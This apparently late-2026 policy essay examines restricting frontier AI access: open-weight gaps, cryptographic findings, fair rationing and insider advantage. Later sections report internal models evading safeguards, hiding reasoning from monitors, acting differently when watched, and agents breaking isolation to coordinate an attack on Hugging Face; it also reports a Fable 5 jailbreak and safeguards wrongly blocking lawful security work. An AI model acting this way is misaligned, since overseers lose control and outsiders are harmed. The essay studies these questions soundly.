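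These figures are for general ability. The gap in hacking skill seems to be longer, perhaps partly because some developers withhold that skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the research group Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a developer never releases its strongest model, the gap between that model and the open ones is longer than any of these figures.

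So a restriction mostly delays harm. Suppose that six months into the hypothetical ban, somebody publishes an open model that makes 90 percent of the harm possible despite the ban. In the first six months, the ban averts $500 million of harm and costs lawful users $100 million. In the next six months, it averts only $50 million at the same cost, so the government should lift it. An indefinite restriction is therefore hard to defend for any capability that open models will soon have, unless something also delays those models.

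A government could try to delay them by banning open weights. Mozilla reports that U.S. policymakers debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have removed copies people already had, and the leading open model comes from China, so much of the danger might have shifted to foreign models. The argument for restricting open weights is stronger in biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic and a delay of even a few months might give governments time to prepare.

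### Milder measures

Milder measures differ in how much they take from lawful users and in whether they still work once the danger has moved.

Rerouting blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, restricts users the least, but it works only as well as the classifiers that decide which requests to block. It corresponds to screening by request instead of by person in the invented example. In Zhang's study, about 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dual-use relevance despite the models' safeguards. Classifiers have improved since, but in November Anthropic still judged its own too weak to release its next models. If that judgement is correct, rerouting is not yet an adequate substitute for withholding those models, and Anthropic's pause passes the third test for now.

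A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, one of the few measures that still work after it publishes the weights. Moonshot left out material on cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous version had scored 33 percent, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. A model that is generally good at programming can apparently work out much of what its developer left out. Removing the material also makes the model less useful to defenders, and Moonshot can't restore the lost skill for people it trusts as easily as Anthropic can loosen a filter.

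Giving defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing, makes good use of the time a restriction provides. It suits software better than biology, because a company can fix a known flaw in days or weeks, whereas early access to a biology model does not quickly produce a vaccine. Even in software, it helps only if people install the fixes. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the NCSC told organisations to expect a large number of them. By the autumn, AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne. His example, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, was the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose maintainers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

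Hardening means making targets more difficult to attack, whatever model the attacker has. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In the invented example, a $100 million hardening programme that halves each misuser's chance of success would avert $500 million of harm, for a net benefit of $400 million. Screening has a larger net benefit if none of the danger moves to other models. But if 90 percent moves, screening's net benefit is only $70 million, while hardening's is still $400 million because it protects people against the other models too. Hardening also weakens the case for a ban, because it leaves less danger for the ban to avert.

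However, hardening is slow and uneven. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Small hospitals have old machines and few staff to replace them, so they may need public money before hardening is a realistic alternative to restricting models. In biology, the equivalent of hardening would be better outbreak detection and stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment, which take years to build.

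For computer security in late 2026, the best policy seems to be hardening, combined with screening and a short head start for defenders whenever a model is far ahead of open models. A complete ban is easier to justify for the most dangerous help with biology, because few people would lose much and the worst possible harm is much greater.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the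 newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The companies could withhold three things here, and the tests give a different answer for each.

The case for withholding the methods is good. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC found the discovery to be new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms in use today. Publishing the methods would therefore give attackers something they probably don't have. Most lawful users lose little by not knowing them, since a bank can move to the newer standards without understanding what is wrong with the old ones. Cryptographers lose more, because they can't check the work or find out whether related systems share the weakness. The companies could reduce this loss by showing the methods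 to a vetted group of outside cryptographers.

Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. A hospital with hundreds of old devices needs to know which to replace first, and it can't learn that from a general warning to upgrade everything. But attackers might also learn from a name where to look, and a skilled group with its own strong model could perhaps find the rest. It is uncertain how long this secrecy can work. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could do so before long. The companies should therefore set a date for naming the algorithms, and bring it forward if there are signs that someone else has found the weaknesses.

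The third possibility is to slow the research itself. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

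*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing down research. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The second test applies here, because if two American companies stop while others continue, the dangerous discoveries will be made by people who may not warn anyone. Harris's point about protection applies too, since breaking an old system takes much the same research as checking whether its replacement is sound.

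The objection is strongest against a long pause. If only two or three companies have models that can do this work, which may be true for a few months, a short pause would move little of the danger elsewhere and might give banks and governments time to upgrade. But a pause would also delay the discovery of any flaws in the new systems, which would be much more expensive to fix after the switch. Unless there is evidence that new attacks are arriving faster than anyone can respond to them, it seems better to continue the research under tight security and keep the methods secret for a limited time.

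Even then, secrecy can protect only what people can still change. If someone has been storing copies of a hospital's encrypted records, hoping to read them later, the hospital can protect the records it sends after switching to a new encryption standard in 2027, but not the copies already taken.

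## If access must be rationed, who should get it and who should decide?

Screening and early access both let some people use a capability before others, so somebody has to choose who goes first. In April, Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, and in June, the US government cleared about 100 organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 before anyone else.

### What safety can justify

Safety restrictions are meant to prevent harm. That purpose justifies a criterion for choosing recipients only if the criterion helps predict how much harm they will cause or prevent.

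An applicant's role in protecting the public often decides whether it gets access. SiliconANGLE reported that the organisations Anthropic added to Glasswing in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. But a role does not show how much difference access would make. Suppose a company serves 100 million people, and access lowers its yearly chance of a major attack from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. That spares 100,000 people a year on average. A hospital that serves 200,000 people, and whose chance falls from 10 to 5 percent, spares 10,000. The company should come first. But if it already has hundreds of security engineers and another strong model, access might lower its chance by only 0.01 percentage points, which would also spare 10,000 people. Anthropic estimates that an attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, but that figure does not show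 how much of the damage access would prevent.

Expected benefit to others is a better basis, because it includes that difference. It also favours people who maintain widely used software, whose repairs protect all its users. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The number of attacks this prevented is harder to estimate. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Defenders may have repaired the others in time, or attackers may have had little use for them.

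Safety most directly supports choosing applicants by their trustworthiness. An honest applicant also needs good security, because a thief could misuse its account. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) therefore requires measures such as multi-factor login. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access, the middle of three levels, can prove its competence with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can instead show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Without that second route, Anthropic would be selecting firms partly by size instead of trustworthiness.

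Need is a good reason for priority when the applicant can use the model safely and has no other protection. In those cases, safety and prioritarianism mostly lead to the same choice. StateScoop reports that Anthropic has set aside $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with smaller governments eligible for up to $100,000 each. If each received the maximum, the credits would cover 150 smaller governments, while the United States has about 90,000 local governments.

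Ability to pay is a poor predictor of danger, since criminal gangs have money too. Anthropic admits only paying customers to the programme. Payment is some evidence of identity, but a passport is better evidence, and Anthropic checks identity anyway. If the real reason for requiring payment is a shortage of computing power, the developer should say so.

Nationality is also a poor measure of danger. A foreign government might force a company under its control to hand over access, but that legitimate concern about the company's legal position can't justify treating every foreign engineer as more dangerous than every American. Such a rule also hinders defence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction can slow patching, split teams and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

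A lottery makes sense when more applicants qualify than the developer can serve. Safety may justify limiting how many people get access, but it isn't a reason to prefer one applicant to another who is equally safe and useful. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to fill a limited number of places in its public health insurance from a waiting list of about 90,000 people. Applicants can't improve their chances in a lottery by lobbying, and the random selection would give researchers a comparison of stronger and weaker models that they now lack. However, a lottery can't replace vetting, and it would be a bad way to choose between a city's water system and a company that wants to test a game.

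### Prescriptions and licences

With prescription drugs, a company makes the drug, a regulator approves it and a doctor decides which patients get it. The doctor owes a duty to the patient, who can ask another doctor for a second opinion. Anthropic fills all three roles for Mythos 5.2, since it makes the model, judges what safeguards it needs and decides who may use it with fewer of them. A rejected applicant can try OpenAI, but OpenAI also fills all three roles for its own models.

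Prescriptions mainly protect the person who takes the drug. Professional licences are a closer comparison, because they also protect third parties. An aspiring commercial pilot can find out what the exam covers and can usually retake it after failing. A licensing authority generally has to give reasons before taking a licence away, and the pilot can contest them. But a licence is better evidence of skill than of good intentions, so an AI developer would still have to monitor what licensed users do.

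Bostrom and Sandberg discussed licences for risky but rewarding cognitive enhancements, which would require people to show that they understood the risks and could handle them responsibly. They noted that a demanding test could exclude people with low cognitive capacity, who might have the most to gain. A similar problem arises with AI if only organisations with certified security staff can get the tools, because a hospital without such staff may need them more.

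In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares Anthropic's programme to banks' "know your customer" checks. A bank learns what is normal for a customer and looks more closely at anything unusual. This works less well for security testers. Their normal work is breaking into systems with permission, so a developer that compares them with ordinary customers will keep blocking that work.

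### Lawful work that gets blocked

In April 2026, security researchers complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was blocking their work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code could reject even a simple follow-up message if something earlier in the conversation had looked like a violation, so the researcher had to start again. Anthropic acknowledged that its new protections might flag legitimate work. Fable 5's large safety margin later caused similar refusals.

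How much vetting helps depends on the level of access granted. The Hacker News reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 security tasks. Without vetting, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest level of the programme, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

Defense Access excludes some kinds of work on purpose, so the 46 blocks do not measure how often it wrongly refuses requests. To measure that, Anthropic would need a sample of requests that independent experts had judged to be lawful and within the user's access level. Anthropic warns approved users on its programme page that it will still block some permitted work, but the page does not give the rate or the share of applicants rejected. The page lists target decision times of two days for Defense Access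 and two weeks for Red Team Access, though heavy demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer.

The programme also leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards unchanged. Even if a hospital's security team gets approval, the ordinary filters still apply to the hospital's infection researchers unless they qualify through the separate biomedical programme.

Some applicants are stopped during verification, before anyone considers their work. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi says he is a certified bug bounty hunter, someone companies pay to report flaws, and is stuck in OpenAI's identity check. Another user, in *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, reports passing the identity check but still getting a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Anthropic had verified the same person immediately. These posts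 can't show how common such failures are, because they come from OpenAI's forum, where people go when something has gone wrong.

OpenAI has admitted that a technical problem led it to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. A user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* had been approved for more than a month before losing access, then reapplied and was rejected. Support staff reportedly confirmed the fault but said they could not restore the earlier approval. The user may have failed a legitimate new requirement, but had no way to find out.

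An applicant's location or size can further limit access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, so an independent tester who needs the next level would have to join or set up an organisation.

### Four conditions for fair rationing

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how a health insurer could fairly refuse to pay for a treatment. Reasonable people disagree about, for example, how far to favour the sickest patients over those who would benefit most. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for a fair process that people could accept without first agreeing on principles. They set four conditions:

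- **Public reasons.** The people who decide publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevant reasons.** Fair-minded people who want to cooperate would accept that these reasons bear on the choice.
- **Appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and those who made it can revise it when they get new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement.** Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the first three conditions hold.

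#### A developer's programme

Anthropic now largely meets the first condition for its general rules. It publishes the evidence it wants for each level, and in October it listed five factors that could count against an organisation: the nature of its work, whether Anthropic could verify it, its legal environment, its customers and the level it wants. But a testing firm that works half for hospitals and half for the police can't tell from this list whether it would pass.

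OpenAI explains less about individual decisions. Its support staff can't give details of the checks behind a failed verification. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an impostor could use a full explanation to pass. But OpenAI could tell applicants whether the problem was their document, their region or their work without explaining how it detects forged passports.

Most of Anthropic's five factors seem relevant. The most debatable is its caution about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Such customers might put a capability to new uses, but some also defend public services, so a closer review is more justified than an automatic refusal.

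Both programmes have weak appeal processes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and advises them to do so if they have stronger evidence. In an email to an approved customer, Anthropic (2026) also described a form for reporting suspected false positives, and said its team reviews the reports. Neither route offers review by anyone outside the company. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt, but its support staff can't override the result.

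How generous an appeal should be depends on how much harm misusers could do. In the earlier screening example, the developer wrongly refuses 100,000 lawful users, who each lose $200 a year, and correctly refuses nine misusers, whose expected harm is $100 million each. An appeal that readmits 80 percent of the lawful users gains them $16 million. The nine misusers' expected harm totals $900 million, so the appeal does more harm than good if it lets in more than about 1.8 percent of them. If the expected harm is only $5 million per misuser, screening is still worthwhile, and the appeal does more good than harm even if it lets in a third of them. A developer should therefore resolve doubtful appeals in the applicant's favour at the lower levels, and demand much stronger evidence for the most dangerous capabilities.

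Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It reviews applications for Specialized Access, the highest level, together with the US government, but this joint review does not give applicants an independent check on the decision.

#### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department did worse at giving public reasons. It sent its order to Anthropic in a confidential letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

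*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside a public one from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5 that helped make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. A government may need to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it can still publish the standard it applies.

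A serious failure of safeguards would be a relevant reason to restrict access. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw the findings behind the order and said they involved prompts designed for defensive work. Restricting only foreigners also did not match the stated danger, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

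The letter imposed a licence requirement, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, so Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence. Its customers had no comparable route. The Next Web (2026) reported that one of them, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order. A week later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls after reassessing the risk that someone would divert the models to other uses, according to the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The department revised its decision fairly quickly, but through talks with Anthropic rather than a procedure open to everyone the order affected.

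Enforcement was also weak. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. By then the order had ended, so the committee could criticise it but not change it.

Daniels and Sabin were thinking of insurers, which can often take months to decide on a policy. A government that learns of a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to hold a hearing before it acts. But Congress could make such orders expire after 14 days unless the government publishes its reasons and hears from the developer and some of its customers. Under that rule, the June order would have come up for renewal on June 26, the day the government partly relaxed it.

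### Who should decide?

Developers know the most about their models and see how people use them. But they also profit from deciding who gets access, because they can sell the restricted versions. This doesn't always make them favour tighter limits. For example, Anthropic planned to give more organisations access to Mythos, and by early May the White House had opposed the plan, according to Claims Journal (2026).

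In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf was responding to Amodei's proposal that developers give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, as some banks do with supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Without that support, the evaluators might end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron. Karpf also expects an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for a job there.

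Karpf also objects that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. That is a reason to examine them closely, but not enough to reject them, since a careful airline also benefits from strict safety rules. The point about enforcement is stronger, because if a developer can end an evaluator's access whenever it likes, the evaluator can't protect rejected applicants from that developer.

A government can bind every developer, and voters can replace it, but it also has its own interests. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos when the June order cut off its access. Leicht's concern about intelligence agencies that prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired may therefore apply here. Politics can also affect a government's decisions about access. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated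 the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

The government has since completed the voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June, under which it would help developers choose "trusted partners" for early access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would learn the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), various officials rather than a single office would review the models, so an excluded company might not know whom to ask. In Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, CNBC's sources say future releases could require the government to approve each partner, but a White House official denies that the government approves private releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that, if the sources are right, the government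 has gained control over distribution without legislation. Kessler gave this worry some support when he told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can also demand access to models for evaluation, but under powers set out in a published law. Hurel accepts that some access decisions involve national security. She objects to a secret threshold, and to a label such as "trusted partner" that may reflect politics more than any technical standard.

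An independent body would avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but no existing one seems ready to take over. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get the two companies' new models to test. The institute has since tested GPT‑6.2 Astra, but it can hardly make independent decisions about access if the developers control when it sees a model.

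In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a law that would strengthen evaluators' position. Developers of models above a certain computing-power threshold would have to let a qualified third party test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on these four grounds and with protection against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

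This would answer much of Karpf's objection, because a developer could no longer send the testers away, but testers could still be tempted by better-paid jobs at the company. The proposal also deals mainly with whether a developer may release a model, whereas trusted access is about who may use one. Amodei compares the proposal to aviation regulation, in which certifying an aircraft is a separate decision from who is fit to fly it.

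The best arrangement would probably divide the work. Legislators would set the permitted grounds for refusal, and developers would check applicants against them. The government could still intervene in an emergency, but only for a limited time. An independent body would hear appeals and audit a sample of refusals. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. Hurel suggests starting with a minimum set of public criteria, because formal standards take longer to agree on.

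One auditor checking four files a day could review a random sample of 200 refusals in 50 working days. If 20 of them were wrong, the share of all refusals that were wrong would probably be between 6 and 14 percent. But the auditor would need a legal right to see the files, including the parts that the developer keeps from the applicant.

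## When does a safety restriction entrench the advantage of those inside it?

Even if the process for choosing who gets a restricted model first is fair, the people chosen get a head start. If the head start fades within months, preventing attacks may justify it. It is much harder to justify if it outlasts the restriction or keeps growing while the restriction is in force.

### How a head start can last

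Suppose a developer gives a restricted model to one small security firm in April and to its rival in October. In those six months the first firm learns which jobs the model does well and which of its reports need checking. The rival will probably learn the same things faster, because people from the first firm will have given talks and changed jobs. A lead in skill therefore tends to shrink once access is equal.

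A lead in customers can outlast the restriction that created it. Suppose two security firms normally split 20 new clients a month equally. If all 20 choose the firm with the better model for the six months to October, that firm gains 120 clients and its rival gains none. Even if they then split new clients equally again, the gap of 120 remains for as long as those clients stay. The first firm may also find it easier to qualify for the next restricted model, because Anthropic accepts a recent credit for finding a flaw as evidence of a testing firm's competence, and a firm that already has a strong model can earn such credits more easily.

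AI developers have a further advantage, because they can use a model to build the next one. Suppose two developers start level, and each doubles the capability of its models once a year. One then starts using its newest model for research, and doubles capability every eight months instead. After two years it has 8 times the original capability and its rival has 4 times, which puts the rival one year behind. After four years the figures are 64 and 16, and the rival is two years behind.

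Real races are less regular than this. The slower developer can copy some of the leader's methods, and research may get harder as models improve. But a bank that uses Mythos to check its software gets no comparable advantage, since finding flaws doesn't help it build a better model. The developer gains most from a restriction in this way, and usually also imposes it.

### Why a constant delay can be a growing gap

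If capability doubles every D months and the public gets each model L months late, insiders have 2^(L/D) times the public's capability. With a six-month delay, this ratio is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, if capability doubles every year, and 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, if it doubles every four months.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
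| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

If the doubling time fell from twelve months to four, the developer would have to cut its release delay from six months to two to keep its lead at a factor of 1.4. A developer could therefore release every model within six months, as promised, and still leave the public further behind each year if doubling keeps speeding up.

Progress seems to have sped up. OpenAI has published figures on how well its base models predict unseen text. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these figures that the models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't measure how fast any useful ability doubles, but it suggests that the lower rows of the table are becoming more relevant.

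The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, also expects the delay before release to grow. Before releasing a model, a developer has to build classifiers and an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for jobs such as designing slides, which its own researchers don't need. All of this slows work on the next model. Releases may also become unpopular once each one threatens another group of office workers, and a developer could avoid some of the anger by keeping its best models in-house. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's subscriptions.

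In a passage that AdamYedidia (2026) quotes at length in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, Patel draws some evidence from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, roughly a third of all use of Claude is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year. The fund estimates that more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and this internal use. These figures come from the fund, not from Anthropic. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's researchers already compete with its customers for scarce chips, and the company decides how to divide them.

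### What the unreleased models can do

The best recent account of the gap between AI companies' internal and public models is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the stronger models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

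Anonymous sources can exaggerate, but some of these models' results are public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model. They contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

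Anyone can read and use these proofs, so mathematics as a whole gained even though outsiders could not use the model. But outsiders had no chance to choose the problems, ask follow-up questions or find the proofs first. A doctoral student who had spent three years on one of the 372 problems may have lost a thesis because the model solved it from a single prompt. If a single prompt was often sufficient, access to the model probably mattered more than skill in using it.

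Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had a similar experience, according to a post on *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong page of short posts. Buckmaster had worked for a year, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI researchers then told him that an internal model had produced a proof. He worried that OpenAI might have trained the model on his Codex sessions, where he and his collaborator, Levent Alpöge, had put their drafts, and he asked about this. Buckmaster was not a complete outsider, since Alpöge works at Anthropic. But even if OpenAI never used the drafts, an outsider in this position has to show unfinished work to a company that may be working on the same problem with a better tool.

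Some of the people Mills spoke to favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Claude Security already does this for one job. This approach is a fairly good way to prevent misuse, but it would let the developer decide which fields get a product. The developer could also enter a profitable field itself, with a model that nobody else there can use.

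### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal limit on the most powerful of these advantages. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make the wait much longer (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The proposal addresses the worry about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds a better one, eventually with no human involvement. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

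Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer of a 14-day wait inadequate. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities, which Häggström treats as an optimistic assumption, the waits, one for each generation, would add up to only 84 days. The real delay could be shorter, because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

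Two estimates take this into account. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

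The waiting period delays insiders' use of the model to improve AI, but it doesn't give outsiders access. A company could comply fully and never release the model. It could also use the model for any other purpose, such as mathematics, from the first day.

Patel would therefore add a condition. No model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Suppose a developer finishes training on day 0 and needs 45 days to prepare safeguards for the public:

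| Rule | When the public gets the model | When it may help build the next one |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | When the developer chooses, if ever | Day 0 |
| Anthropic's experiment | When the developer chooses, if ever | Day 14 |
| Amodei's proposed law | When the developer chooses, if ever | Day 60 to 90 |
| Patel's amendment | Day 45 | Day 135 |

Under Patel's rule, a developer that never releases a model can never use it for this research. This gives the developer an incentive to prepare releases faster, since every day it saves brings its own research forward by a day. Patel hopes the rule would also alert the public and governments, help developers find faults in their models and keep power from concentrating inside the leading company.

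The same incentive could make a developer careless. If it thinks its safeguards need 30 more days of work, it loses 30 days of research by waiting, so somebody outside the company would have to judge whether the safeguards were ready. The law would also have to define a public release, because a developer could otherwise technically comply by offering the model to everyone at $10,000 an answer, or by serving only a few hundred customers a day.

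Patel's rule would deliberately leave some gaps. The public version could have stronger safeguards, so releasing Fable would have allowed Anthropic to use Mythos in its research. The hospital might still not get the security functions it wants. Patel also thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up during the wait. But a small American company that wants to compete with Anthropic would get the same refusals. The rule would help ordinary users a lot but would-be rivals much less, and it is the exclusion of rivals that does most to keep the leading developers ahead.

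### Is a model too dangerous for the public also too dangerous for research?

Patel expects developers to object that their best models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is then far too dangerous to build its successor, and compares using it for that work anyway to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it isn't safe in the park. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. Patel concludes that the problems a developer must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build another.

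This doesn't follow when the danger comes from users. A hospital can consistently keep morphine away from visitors while letting nurses handle it. In the earlier hypothetical ban, ten people in a million wanted to misuse a capability. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have about a 1 percent chance of employing even one such person. A model that obeys whoever instructs it could be dangerous if released to the public but fairly safe if used only by a small, vetted staff, at least for biological weapons.

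Patel's argument is much stronger when the danger comes from the model itself, which is largely the danger Mills's sources describe. They say that models trained by trial and error learn to get around safeguards if cheating earns a higher score, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. Vetting the staff does not prevent this. In July, unreleased OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack harmed outsiders even though no outsider could use the models. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of the point, telling Mills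 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A developer can reply that it watches its own agents more closely than it could watch millions of customers. It can record every action, limit what the agents can reach and have employees check their work. This may justify some internal use, but the agents also work next to the company's most sensitive systems, and the break-in shows that isolation can fail.

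Patel also suggests that a trouble-free period in public is good evidence that a model is ready for research. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay very convincing, doubts this, and there is reason to. Customers mostly ask for help with code, letters and spreadsheets, which gives a model few opportunities to sabotage its successor. If the model can tell when people are watching, 90 trouble-free days in public may reveal little about how it would behave inside a training run. Public use is better for exposing faults that appear in ordinary work or that thousands of curious people can find by trying.

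A company that withholds a model should say which danger it has in mind. Using the model internally is consistent with a fear that customers would commit crimes with it. But if the company fears that it can't control the model, it should restrict its own use at least as much as the public's.

### Mixed motives

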